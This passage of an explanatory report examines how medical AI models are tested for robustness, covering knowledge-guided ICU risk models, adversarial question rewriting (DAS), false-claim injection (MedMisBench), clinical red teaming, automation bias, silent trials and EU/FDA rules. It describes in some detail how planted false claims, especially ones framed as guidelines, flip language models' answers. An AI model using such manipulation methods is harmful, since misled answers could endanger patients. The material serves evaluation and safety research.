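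- ŷ is the predicted risk, y is what happened to the patient, and L is the ordinary loss.
- zᵢ is how many standard deviations vital sign i is from its ideal value.
- uᵢ is the risk the rule expects from that vital sign alone. It rises on both sides of the ideal value, in a U shape. aᵢ sets how steeply it rises, and bᵢ is the risk at the ideal value.
- wᵢ is the weight of each vital sign, and λ is the weight of all the rules together.

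Pias considers a patient with a systolic pressure of 200 and a glucose level of 300, which are 4 and 4.75 standard deviations above average. With a = 0.01 and b = 0.1, the expected risks are 0.26 and about 0.33. If the model predicts 0.7 and the patient dies, the ordinary loss is 0.357. Adding the penalties of 0.194 and 0.140, each weighted by λ = 0.5, brings the total loss to about 0.52.

In this example, the penalty pulls the model away from a confident and correct warning, because the penalty alone is smallest at a predicted risk of about 0.29, the average of the two expected risks. The rules treat each vital sign separately, so they cannot account for two dangerous signs together being worse than either alone. Pias chose the settings by hand because no established formula links each vital sign to a risk of death.

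The table compares an LSTM trained with and without the rules. "Altered" rows use edited records, and "real" rows use actual MIMIC-III patients.

| Test | Sensitivity: without → with rules | Specificity: without → with rules | AUROC: without → with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered glucose | 0% → 94% | 100% → 88% | 0.58 → 0.98 |
| Altered breathing rate | 18% → 83% | 100% → 100% | 0.92 → 0.99 |
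| Altered systolic pressure | 8% → 97% | 100% → 69% | 0.74 → 0.94 |
| Real patients, all | 58% → 65% | 89% → 76% | 0.85 → 0.77 |
| Real patients, critically high glucose | 73% → 100% | 80% → 4% | 0.86 → 0.64 |
| Real patients, critically slow breathing | 67% → 100% | 77% → 54% | 0.88 → 0.85 |
| Real patients, critically low systolic pressure | 78% → 80% | 75% → 57% | 0.85 → 0.73 |

The gains on altered patients are large, but the test is based on the same assumption that the training added, that values far from normal mean high risk. The model became worse at telling which real patients would die, with AUROC falling overall and in all three critical groups in the table. A transformer trained the same way also became more sensitive overall, from 58% to 68%, while its AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.76.

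Among the 65 patients with critically high glucose, the ordinary LSTM flagged 11 of the 15 who died and gave false alarms for 10 of the 50 survivors. With the rules, it flagged all 15 but also 48 of the 50 survivors. The dissertation's text presents this as detecting all 65 high-risk cases, but an alarm for any glucose reading of 250 or above would also detect them all, without a model.

Pias argues that in intensive care, missing a patient in crisis may do far more harm than a false alarm. That is a fair reason to accept some extra alarms, but the ordinary LSTM ranked patients better, so lowering its threshold would probably have reached the same overall sensitivity with fewer false alarms.

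Giving the model the medical rules as extra inputs, without changing the loss, hardly altered its responses. Using a linear penalty instead of a curved one did not clearly help either. Increasing λ made the model react more sharply to abnormal values, so a hospital could in principle choose a lower λ for a milder reaction, but the dissertation does not report how λ affects accuracy on real patients.

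### Combining a model with rules after training

For sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, Pias left the trained model unchanged and averaged its output with that of a rule-based decision tree:

final risk = m × (model's risk) + (1 − m) × (rules' risk)

The model was XGBoost, and the rules came from a standard score for organ failure based on platelets, bilirubin and creatinine. The test set had 3,956 patients, of whom 285 developed sepsis.

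The dissertation reports that the combination improved early detection by 4%. This matches the rise in sensitivity from 71% to 75% when the model and a stepwise version of the rules had equal weight. But the share of alarms that were correct fell from 71% to 26%, and the AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.86. The combination found about 11 more cases of sepsis but raised more than 500 extra false alarms. A smoother version of the rules raised fewer false alarms but found fewer cases than XGBoost alone.

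Pias and colleagues suggest that rules could also act as a separate safeguard, checking for obvious emergencies first and passing only the remaining patients to the model. An alarm for an oxygen saturation of 60% would then not depend on what the model had learned. They warn that it takes a lot of work to write good rules for measurements that change over time, and that a filter which sends too many unusual patients for review would create a new burden.

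### Training on altered patients

None of these remedies involved training a model on the altered patients, so none is counterfactual training. Pias and colleagues doubt that adding data can solve the problem, because patients can be critically ill in more ways than any training set can cover. But the results with SMOTE and AdaSyn are weak evidence for this, because these methods cannot produce values beyond those already in the data. In Virginia Tech's press release, senior researcher Danfeng Yao is more open to adding data, suggesting carefully designed synthetic samples to diversify training sets, though she considers medical knowledge the more fundamental remedy.

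Research on clinical trials offers an early idea for choosing such samples. Models in this field predict how a patient would do with and without a treatment. An "adversarial patient" is a slightly altered record that changes one of those predictions or the difference between them. For example, a small change in a baby's birth weight might turn "treatment will not help" into "treatment will help". A real patient has only one of the two outcomes, so nobody can check both predictions.

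In simulated trials, training a model on adversarially altered patient data improved its estimates of who benefits from treatment. The alterations did not change the features that most strongly determine the benefit, so the model stayed sensitive to those features while learning to ignore changes in the others.

An intensive-care version could protect critical vital signs in the same way. It would keep the label when a reading changes by no more than ordinary measurement error, and raise the target risk when breathing or blood pressure moves into a dangerous range. Where there are enough real patients, the target should come from their outcomes. For example, 15 of 65 patients with very high glucose died, which justifies a raised risk but not a prediction of certain death. For rarer conditions, such as very low glucose, doctors would have to set the target, and their estimates for the same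 record can be as far apart as 0.40 and 0.90.

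## Why can a model pass robustness tests and still fail in clinical use?

A robustness test covers only the changes its designers chose, usually reports an average result, and leaves out the staff who act on the model's answers. A model can therefore pass and still fail patients, because clinical use involves changes the test didn't cover, because a rare error hidden by the average can be fatal, or because a doctor trusts a wrong answer. Some tests, by contrast, are so much harsher than ordinary care that a 90% failure rate is a poor guide to how often the model would err in practice.

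### Tests that don't resemble care

*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (Chang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies from 2024 and 2025 that tested the robustness of language models on medical tasks. Two physicians judged whether each test resembled routine care. They counted a test as plausible if a practising clinician might ask a model such a question, even one with incomplete or wrong information. Eleven studies (33%) met this standard, 19 did not, and three mixed plausible and implausible tests.

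In 15 of the 19 implausible studies, the problem was that the tester was trying to deceive the model, for example by asking it to explain why a wrong answer is right. Three others used formats that no clinic produces, such as a case description with placeholders instead of the key medical terms, and one swapped the patient's sex. Even among the studies that involved experts, only eight of 19 were plausible.

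Doctors do receive wrong information in ordinary care, when a patient misremembers a drug or a colleague leaves something out at handover, and the review accepts tests of this kind. But nearly all the studies gave the model one isolated prompt, whereas a real diagnosis develops over hours or days as results arrive. *Prompt-Induced Output Variability and Structured-Output Integrity in Local Open Large Language Models* raises questions that adversarial attacks do not answer, such as whether ordinary differences in wording or urgency change the advice, whether they affect treatment more than diagnosis, and whether the effects build up over a conversation.

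The 33% figure depends on judgement, because the physicians gave each study one of three labels. It also describes the tests and not the models, so it doesn't show that models do badly on plausible cases. It does mean that a good result on most of these tests would be weak evidence of how a model will perform in routine care. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar view after checking 53 medical benchmarks for language models against 46 criteria. It found a widespread disconnect from clinical practice, and many benchmarks did not test robustness.

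### How fixed questions flatter models

For many medical language models, developers report scores on MedQA, a public set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Because the questions are public, a model may have been trained on them, and developers can tune their models to them. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, tried to get around this with DAS, a system that rewrites the questions during the test. They applied it to 15 language models, and to a sixteenth in the robustness tests, all from mid-2025 or earlier.

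The models' median accuracy on a medical exam was 86% when the instructions stated that only one option was correct. It fell to 80% when they stated that more than one could be correct, and the scores of three models fell by more than 35%. The medical content was the same, so these three models' high scores depended heavily on the exam's format.

For the main test, Pan and colleagues took 100 questions that each model had answered correctly and altered them in six ways:

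| Alteration | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Add irrelevant details, such as a relative's illness | Unchanged |
| Add remarks that favour a wrong answer, such as "most colleagues agree" | Unchanged |
| Add more wrong options that look plausible | Unchanged |
| Replace the correct option with "none of the options are correct" | Changed |
| Ask which options are *not* the best treatment | Changed |
| Make a measurement physically impossible and add an option that says so | Changed |

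Another language model ran the test in up to five rounds. In each round it applied one or more alterations to the original question and checked the tested model's answer. The test stopped at the first wrong answer, and the question counted as a failure. Otherwise, the language model running the test reviewed what had not worked and tried something else.

By this count, a median of 94% of the previously correct answers failed. The best model, o4-mini, failed on 69%. The average failure rate was 86.7% for proprietary models and 98% for open ones.

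Some of these failures reflect harder questions rather than a weak grasp of medicine. If a question has five options and one is correct, the reversed version requires the model to select the other four, and a partly correct answer counts as wrong. A model that judges each option correctly 90% of the time, independently, would get all five right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Reversing the question was the most effective alteration, with an average failure rate of 60%.

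Pan and colleagues place reversed questions at the least plausible end of their own scale, and typing errors and misinformed patients at the most plausible end. They argue that a model that fails on a reversed question has memorised the answer without understanding the medicine. That is one explanation, but a person who understands the medicine can also get a question wrong because it has a "not" in it. Two physicians checked samples of the altered questions and judged 86% to 97% of them valid, depending on the alteration. Physicians could also answer the altered questions under the same rules as a further check. Chang and colleagues included an early version of the study in their review and classified it as not resembling real care.

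### Worst-case and typical failure rates

Repeated attempts also push the failure rate up. If each altered question has a probability p of causing an error, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one error in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With five attempts, this gives:

| Errors per altered question | Questions failed within five attempts |
|---|---|
| 5% | 23% |
| 21% | 69% |
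| 43% | 94% |

A model that answers more than half of altered questions correctly could therefore still have a failure rate of 94%. The real attempts were not independent, because the program learned from earlier rounds and some questions are harder than others. Most models also failed within three rounds, which suggests they answered more than 43% of altered questions wrong. But the formula shows why 94% is not the chance that a model gives a wrong answer when a case contains something unexpected.

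The typical failure rate in care depends on how often each kind of change occurs:

typical rate = Σ (share of cases with the change) × (share of those cases in which it causes an error)

Suppose one consultation in ten contains a distracting detail, and the model errs in 20% of those. Such details then cause an error in 2% of consultations. If a search tried five of them on every question and counted any error as a failure, the same model's failure rate would be 67%.

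A hospital that wants to know how many errors to expect needs the typical error rate. The worst-case rate matters more if someone might mislead the model on purpose, or if a single case offers many chances for error. In a consultation of ten exchanges with a 3% risk of error in each, the risk of at least one error is 26%.

A worst-case failure rate also reflects only the failures that the search could find. DAS searched six kinds of alteration, which did not include a missing blood result or a new treatment guideline. A model with a low failure rate on this test could still fail often in a hospital where such problems are common.

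In a second test, Pan and colleagues used 192 open-ended cases from HealthBench, a collection with scoring criteria written by physicians. For each of the six strongest models, the program picked a criterion the model had met, such as referring the patient to an emergency department, and altered the case once to try to make the model miss it. On average, the models missed the criterion in 76% of the altered cases. Because each case was altered only once, repeated attempts cannot explain this result. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the alterations judged 92% to 97% of them valid.

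Chance may explain part of it, though, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. A model that recommends the emergency department in 60% of its answers to a case will omit that recommendation from about 40% of its repeat answers, even when the case is unchanged. To measure the effect of the alterations, researchers would have to ask the unaltered questions again and subtract the share of criteria that the models miss anyway.

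### One false claim

Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *MedMisBench*, and their test is easier to interpret. They took 10,932 medical questions from five existing collections and used a language model to write false claims supporting the wrong options. In the main test, they added one such claim to each question without searching for the most damaging one. The table gives averages for 11 model configurations, some of which are the same model with more or less reasoning.

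| What the model sees | Accuracy | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 71.1% | – |
| The question and one false claim | 38.0% | 51.5% |
| A true statement for the right option and a false claim for every wrong one | 70.5% | 18.7% |

When a false claim changed a model's answer from correct to wrong, the model usually chose the option the claim supported. The models were therefore following the claim, not just becoming less reliable in general.

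The apparent source of the claim made a large difference. Claims presented as a patient's belief changed 18.5% of correct answers, while plain statements changed 65.2% and claims attributed to a guideline, discharge note or hospital procedure changed 69.5%. This is worrying because clinical systems often add such documents to a model's prompt. An outdated guideline in the hospital's files would reach the model in the form most likely to change its answers. However, a model that ignored official documents would be useless in a hospital with its own valid rules.

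The models with the best exam results were not the hardest to mislead. Gemini 3.1 Pro with high reasoning effort answered 83.5% of the original questions correctly, but a false claim changed 65.0% of those answers. GPT-5.4 with medium effort answered 81.3% correctly and lost 36.1% of those answers. More reasoning made GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly harder to mislead, but the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite became easier to mislead, with the share of correct answers it lost rising from 37.5% to 54.0%.

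Clinicians, medical students and clinical researchers checked 89 items. They judged that the original answer was still correct after the false claim was added in 84.3% of them, and that 80.9% were clinically plausible. Some of the changed answers may therefore have been defensible, though fewer than half. The 51.5% rate applies only to cases that contain a false claim, and the study does not measure how many real cases do.

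A model may also do better as part of a larger system. On the hardest set of questions, false claims turned 16.1% of correct answers wrong for a version of Gemini 3.1 Pro that could search the web and check its sources, compared with 81.5% without search. For Flash-Lite with search, the figure was still 40.7%. Warning models that the added information might be false helped less, lowering the rate by 10 to 14 percentage points in a smaller test of three models.

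### Errors that an average hides

The last row of the MedMisBench table shows how an average can hide new errors. Accuracy hardly changed (70.5% compared with 71.1%), but the models lost almost a fifth of their correct answers, or roughly 13 in every 100 questions. About as many questions went from wrong to right. A hospital that compared only the two averages would conclude that the added claims did no harm.

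An average also gives every error the same weight. To find out how serious the errors were, Zhou and colleagues had their panel review 89 responses from three strong models to questions with a false claim. In 34 (38.2%), the model accepted the claim and gave a wrong answer that could have caused serious harm. Another 41 were wrong with low or moderate potential for harm. That makes 75 wrong answers out of 89, a higher share than in the benchmark as a whole, so 38.2% probably overestimates the rate across all responses. But the review shows that many of the errors could seriously harm patients.

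Feier, Kocaman and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, looked for rare failures directly. (Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail.) They gave 11 language models 690 invented clinical scenarios, many with missing, conflicting or misleading details, and scored each response from 0 to 1. These are some of the results:

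| Model | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| X-BAI | 0.984 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 | 0.979 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.973 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.948 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.887 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.791 | 0.00 |

A model can fail a scenario completely and still have a high average score, because one zero among 690 scenarios lowers an average of 0.98 by only 0.0014. Claude Opus 4.1 had one of the highest averages but failed at least one scenario completely. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, had a lower average but never scored below 0.53.

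Feier and colleagues conclude that a model's worst response is more informative about safety than its average. But the worst score is unstable because it depends on a single answer, and it can fall but never rise as researchers add scenarios. A model with one zero among 690 scores may be safer than a model with fifty scores of 0.5, depending on what went wrong. The number of dangerous errors in each type of emergency would be more useful than either the worst score or the average.

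The scores also call for caution because GPT-5 made the first assessment of every response, including its own. People reviewed about 10% of the responses, including all those from high-risk scenarios. Most of their corrections concerned emergencies such as chest pain and suicidal thoughts, where GPT-5 had scored sympathetic answers too highly even though they left out a necessary safety step. All the researchers work for John Snow Labs, a healthcare AI company, and they presented the study at a workshop. The study is good evidence that a model can have a high average score and still fail completely in places, but weaker evidence about which model is safest.

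Gurram's model reported few of the findings that had been erased from images overall, but it missed every pneumothorax in images from a new source. The average score on edited images can also improve just because the model's answer threshold moved or because the edits left traces of disease.

### The doctor as a backstop

Hospitals usually plan to have a doctor check the model's output. This protects patients only if the doctor notices when the model is wrong and overrules it. Doctors also make mistakes without AI. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable more than half a million people a year in the United States. A fair test is therefore whether doctors make fewer serious errors with the model than without it.

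Early research on altered images addressed a narrower question, whether radiologists could detect tampering. In 2021, *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* used 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women to create images in which cancer appeared or disappeared. Five breast radiologists tried to spot the altered images over five sessions, and the researchers also tested whether teaching them about such images helped. These radiologists knew that some images were fake and did not have to make a diagnosis, whereas a radiologist with a full list of patients has no particular reason to look for tampering. Edits in later research can be very hard to detect. In Ilanchezian and colleagues' study, ophthalmologists and AI researchers did little better than chance at spotting them.

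The more common danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest experimental estimate. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

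| Radiologists' experience | Correct readings, right suggestion | Correct readings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the system's suggestion was wrong. They may have done better with right suggestions partly because those suggestions helped them. The researchers also chose the error rate, and they arranged the first ten cases so that the radiologists would trust the system. The figures therefore can't be used to predict how often radiologists would make mistakes by following a real product's suggestions.

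*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulation in which 223 healthcare professionals made diagnoses with and without AI advice. Correct advice made an accurate decision about ten times as likely (presumably this refers to the odds), while wrong advice made the professionals significantly less accurate than they were without AI. Whether AI support helps patients therefore depends on how often it is wrong and in which cases.

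It is less clear how well experience protects doctors. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 residents in breast imaging, more training had a strong protective effect (odds ratio 0.09), but the sample was small and the residents read written descriptions instead of images. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) conclude from a randomised experiment with 225 physicians that expertise and the final say over decisions are not enough to make conversational AI safe.

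*A large language model for complex cardiology care* also provides evidence that checking a model's responses works. In its randomised trial, general cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations (invented or unsupported statements) in 6.5% of the responses from a language model called AMIE. Cardiologists overseeing the model caught most of these, and together they made fewer errors overall. The 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it may leave out errors they did not notice.

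The results from cardiology and mammography may differ because some errors are easier to check. In one of the cardiology examples, the model described a feature of a heart scan that the scan report did not mention, which a doctor can catch by rereading the report. Rechecking a mammogram takes as much skill as reading it the first time. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also notes that people rely more on AI when its output is hard to verify, and that adding explanations does not consistently help. If this is right, doctors are a weak safeguard against missed findings in particular. A false alarm gives the doctor something to check, whereas a missed pneumothorax leaves the X-ray unflagged, like the normal ones.

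Doctors can also fail to benefit when the model is right. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to a language model and 74% for those without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Making a model more robust could likewise fail to improve doctors' decisions. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a randomised simulation that found a sign of overreliance, and suggests that the value of diagnostic AI may depend on how well its advice fits into the doctor's reasoning during the consultation.

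### Why stress tests are still worth running

Stress tests are still useful. Chang and colleagues criticise unrealistic tests but consider them essential for finding technical faults, and want researchers to use them alongside plausible ones. Stress tests cost little to run and can reveal a fault before any patient depends on the model. They can also cover emergencies too rare to appear in ordinary test data, which is how Pias and colleagues found that risk models did not react to critically low blood glucose.

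Failing a test usually reveals more than passing it. For example, suppose 50 of 100 models have a dangerous fault. A stress test detects the fault in 30 of them and misses it in 20. It also wrongly fails 10 of the 50 sound models because some of the altered cases are invalid.

| | Dangerous fault | No dangerous fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fails the test | 30 | 10 |
| Passes the test | 20 | 40 |

Of the 40 models that fail the test, 30 (75%) have the fault, but so do 20 (33%) of the 60 that pass. Passing therefore lowers the probability that a model has the fault from 50% to 33%, which is some reassurance but far too little for a model that will read emergency scans. If the researchers removed all the invalid test cases, only faulty models would fail, but the same 20 faulty models would still pass.

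A failure is also useful because it gives engineers an example to examine. Based on Zhou and colleagues' results, for instance, they could start with official-looking documents. Pan and colleagues propose feeding the failed cases back into training. That may well fix those cases, but researchers then need new kinds of alteration to find out whether the model has improved more generally.

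## What evidence would show that a robustly trained model is safe for patients?

A robustly trained model would have to keep finding dangerous conditions in new patients and new hospitals, and patients would have to do at least as well with it as without it. Robust accuracy covers only a small part of this. The evidence can build up in six steps, ordered so that cheap tests on stored cases reveal most faults before the model can harm anyone:

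| Step | What success rules out | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists check the edited cases | Widespread wrong labels | The model may recognise only one editing tool |
| Tests on new kinds of alteration | Dependence on the alterations used in training | All the cases may come from one hospital |
| Tests at other hospitals | Dependence on one hospital's scanners, patients or habits | A good average may hide a missed disease |
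| Results by condition and severity | A high miss rate in a particular emergency | Stored cases may be cleaner than live ones |
| Silent running beside normal care | Failures on live data and an unmanageable number of alarms | Staff may ignore the model or trust it too much |
| A trial with patient outcomes | Serious overall harm, or no benefit, in the trial's setting | Patients, equipment or the model may change later |

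### Tests on stored cases

Wrong labels can make a dangerous model look good. Suppose an editing tool tries to erase a lesion from each of 100 images and fails in ten, but all 100 are labelled lesion-free. A perfect model would report a lesion in those ten images and be marked wrong each time. A model that reports a lesion in only three images would score better, despite missing at least seven visible lesions. Specialists therefore need to check a sample of the edits without knowing which images are edited, and researchers should set the acceptable failure rate in advance, as Gurram did.

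Testing on new alterations means keeping a whole type of change out of training, not just some of the images. If the training used inpainting and contrast changes, the test could use motion blur, a different editing tool and an attack adapted to the defence. In Gurram's study, tests with unfamiliar editing tools revealed a weakness that tests with the familiar one would have missed.

The next kind of evidence comes from tests on real cases from other hospitals. Researchers should run the ordinary and robust versions of the model on the same cases, because otherwise a difference in scores may come from the patients rather than the training.

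Measuring results for each condition takes many more patients than measuring an overall average. If a model misses none of n patients with a condition, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). For a model that found all of 48 pneumothoraxes, that limit is about 6%. To show that the rate is below 1%, the test would need about 300 pneumothoraxes, and the model would have to find them all. If one X-ray in 100 showed a pneumothorax, this would require collecting about 30,000 X-rays or searching archives for positive cases. The 300 would also have to include small and early cases, since a model can find large pneumothoraxes and miss small ones.

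### When does robust training prevent more misses than it causes?

A model can pass all these tests and still be a bad exchange for the one it replaces, because robust training may lower sensitivity on ordinary cases. The figures in this example are invented:

| Patients with the disease | Ordinary training | Robust training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | 90% found | 87% found | 3 points lower |
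| Altered cases | 10% found | 70% found | 60 points higher |

Let p be the share of patients with the disease whose cases are altered. Robust training prevents more misses than it causes if

60 × p > 3 × (1 − p), which means p > 3/63 ≈ 4.8%

For every 1,000 patients with the disease, the numbers work out like this:

| Share of cases altered | Extra misses, ordinary cases | Misses prevented, altered cases | Overall |
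|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29.7 | 6.0 | About 24 more misses |
| 4.8% | 28.6 | 28.8 | About even |
| 10% | 27.0 | 60.0 | 33 fewer misses |

The break-even point depends heavily on the loss on ordinary cases. If the loss were 12 points, roughly the drop in clean accuracy in Dong and colleagues' two-class test on retinal photographs, the break-even point would be 12/72, or 17%. Even a modest loss is hard to measure precisely with a small test set. If the true loss could be anywhere from 1 to 5 points, the break-even point could be from 1.6% to 7.7%.

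The gain from robust training has to be measured on alterations that occur in patients' cases. An attack may reduce an ordinary model's sensitivity to 10%, but a change of scanner might only reduce it to 80%. If robust training raised that to 85%, the gain would be 5 points instead of the 60 gained under attack, and more than 37.5% of cases would have to be altered for the training to raise overall sensitivity. Combining the 60-point gain under attack with the frequency of new scanners would greatly overstate the training's benefit.

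This calculation also treats all misses as equal. To weight them by severity, let h be the average harm from each extra miss and g the average harm from each miss prevented:

break-even share = 3h / (3h + 60g)

Suppose a miss in a critical case counts as much as 20 other misses:

| Which misses are critical? | h | g | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same proportion of both | Equal to g | Equal to h | 4.8% |
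| A third of the extra misses, a tenth of those prevented | 7.3 | 2.9 | 11% |
| All the extra misses, none of those prevented | 20 | 1 | 50% |
| None of the extra misses, all of those prevented | 1 | 20 | 0.25% |

So the same two sensitivities can justify robust training in one department and rule it out in another. A hospital can measure the share of altered cases, but the weight of 20 is a value judgement for clinicians and patients. The calculation also leaves out false alarms, which would need their own weight.

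### Silent running beside normal care

In a silent trial, the model analyses new patients as they arrive, but staff don't see its output. Researchers later compare its answers with the patients' final diagnoses.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicted from ultrasound scans which infants with a swollen kidney had a blockage. The researchers first ran it silently, so its predictions did not affect any infant's care. In that first run, its AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. The researchers found that the children's ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all shifted. After they corrected for this, the model reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.91 on two further sets of silent data.

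A hospital could run the standard and robustly trained versions of a model on the same patients without showing the results to the treating doctors. Specialists would then review the cases where the two versions disagree, without knowing which version gave which answer. The hospital could use these reviews to count the misses that robust training adds and prevents, without estimating p. It would also have to follow up a sample of patients for whom both versions reported nothing, because a disease missed by both versions and the doctor would not appear in the records.

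Rare emergencies make a silent trial slow. A hospital with 50 pneumothoraxes a year would need six years to collect 300, so several hospitals would have to take part. The protocol also needs a rule for what happens when the silent model flags an emergency that the doctor seems to have missed. If the researchers say nothing, the patient could die, but each time they intervene, they change the normal care that the model is being compared with.

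### A trial with patient outcomes

Silent running cannot show how staff will respond. A randomised trial can, by comparing what happens to patients with and without the model.

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Chin-Sheng Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports such a trial, with 39 physicians and 15,965 hospital patients. An AI model read each patient's electrocardiogram, and in the intervention group it alerted the physician when it predicted a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the intervention group had died, compared with 4.3% of the control group. The estimated reduction in the rate of death was 17%, but the uncertainty range was 1% to 30%.

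That is much stronger evidence about patients than any accuracy score, but it reflects the whole arrangement, including what the physicians did after an alert. It does not show whether another way of training the model would have saved more people. A trial comparing an ordinary model with a robust one would probably have to detect a smaller difference, and detecting a difference half as large requires about four times as many patients. It may therefore be more practical to choose between training methods during silent running and then test the chosen model against normal care.

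Studies by Han, Martínez-Martínez, Roschewitz, Cooke and their colleagues, and by Gurram, tested robustly trained models on stored images. Studies by Qu and Färber, and by Shen and colleagues, used stored records or written questions. None of these studies ran a model silently on live cases or measured patient outcomes in a trial. A commercial model trained this way may have been tested further without readers knowing, because a trial report need not explain how the manufacturer trained the model.

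### What EU law requires

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, mentions adversarial examples by name. In the version on the European Commission's *Article 15* page in April 2026, high-risk systems must have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which can include having backup plans. They must also resist attempted manipulation by outsiders. Where appropriate, the manufacturer must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples.

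Adversarial training and screening incoming images for tampering are both possible measures, but Article 15 of the EU AI Act prescribes neither and sets no minimum robustness score. It requires the Commission only to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, by Nolte and colleagues, identifies shortcomings in these provisions and aims to inform the standards that would add detail to them.

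Nolte and colleagues also distinguish adversarial robustness from "natural" robustness, which often concerns distribution shift. A change of scanner would presumably fall under the general duty of resilience rather than the rule on attacks. Article 15 does not specifically mention models that keep the same answer when the patient's condition has changed. The duty to be accurate arguably covers this fault, but a manufacturer could test thoroughly against pixel noise and never check for it.

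These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, set two dates for high-risk systems. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in one annex to the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, which include medical devices. According to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. Another firm's briefing, Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, explains that such devices have to meet the AI Act's requirements as well as existing device law. ("IVDs" are in vitro diagnostics, such as blood tests.)

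The Omnibus leaves two openings that matter for patients:

- **Older systems.** A system already on the market before the relevant date generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030.
- **Overlap with device law.** The Commission can limit specific duties, including those in Article 15, where device law protects people at least as well. It has to specify these cases by 2 August 2027, so the exact requirements for medical AI are still open.

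The European Parliament and Council also extended the AI Act's rules on real-world testing to regulated products, subject to safeguards and existing device law. This could make such testing easier to arrange, but it does not require manufacturers to show better patient outcomes.

### What US regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. In July 2026, its most relevant document, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), was still a non-binding draft marked "not for implementation". FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* puts the final version on the "B-list" of documents that FDA planned to publish that year as resources permitted.

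The draft's recommendations match the six steps quite closely until the last two:

| Step | What the FDA draft recommends |
|---|---|
| Checking edited cases | Explain how any synthetic data were made and why they suit the purpose |
| New kinds of alteration | Test reasonably foreseeable changes in inputs and conditions of use, depending on the risk |
| Other hospitals | Test at sites not used for development; at least three varied US sites "may be appropriate" |
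| Condition and severity | Report subgroups, including disease variables, site and equipment |
| Silent running | No fixed requirement; a prospective study is one possible design |
| Patient outcomes | One of several acceptable types of evidence |

FDA also wants test data processed only in ways that represent real use. Edited images can therefore supplement a test on real patients but would be a poor replacement for one. For AI that helps doctors interpret images, the main evidence is typically a reader study, which compares doctors' performance with and without the AI. Such a study can show whether doctors rely too much on the AI, but not whether patients live longer.

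The draft's recommendation on subgroups is too weak for critical cases. Unless a manufacturer makes a specific claim about a subgroup, its study has to include only a reasonable number of those patients, which may be too few for a statistically reliable result. A manufacturer could follow the draft and still leave considerable doubt about how often its device misses a rare emergency.

FDA wants manufacturers to describe how they trained the model, including the loss function, any synthetic data and the choice of threshold. But the guidance sections on data, model development and validation do not recommend a particular training method or set a minimum robustness score. FDA also asks whether the tested version differs from the released one. Further training can change what a model detects, as it did when the third stage of Gurram's training removed the model's ability to detect pneumothorax.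 A manufacturer that plans to retrain a model after release can describe the changes in advance under FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

The draft adds AI-specific threats to FDA's general guidance on medical device cybersecurity (the National Law Review cites the 2023 edition). Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations* lists the risks that manufacturers of connected devices should address, including data poisoning, performance drift and "model evasion", which is the effect of an adversarial example.

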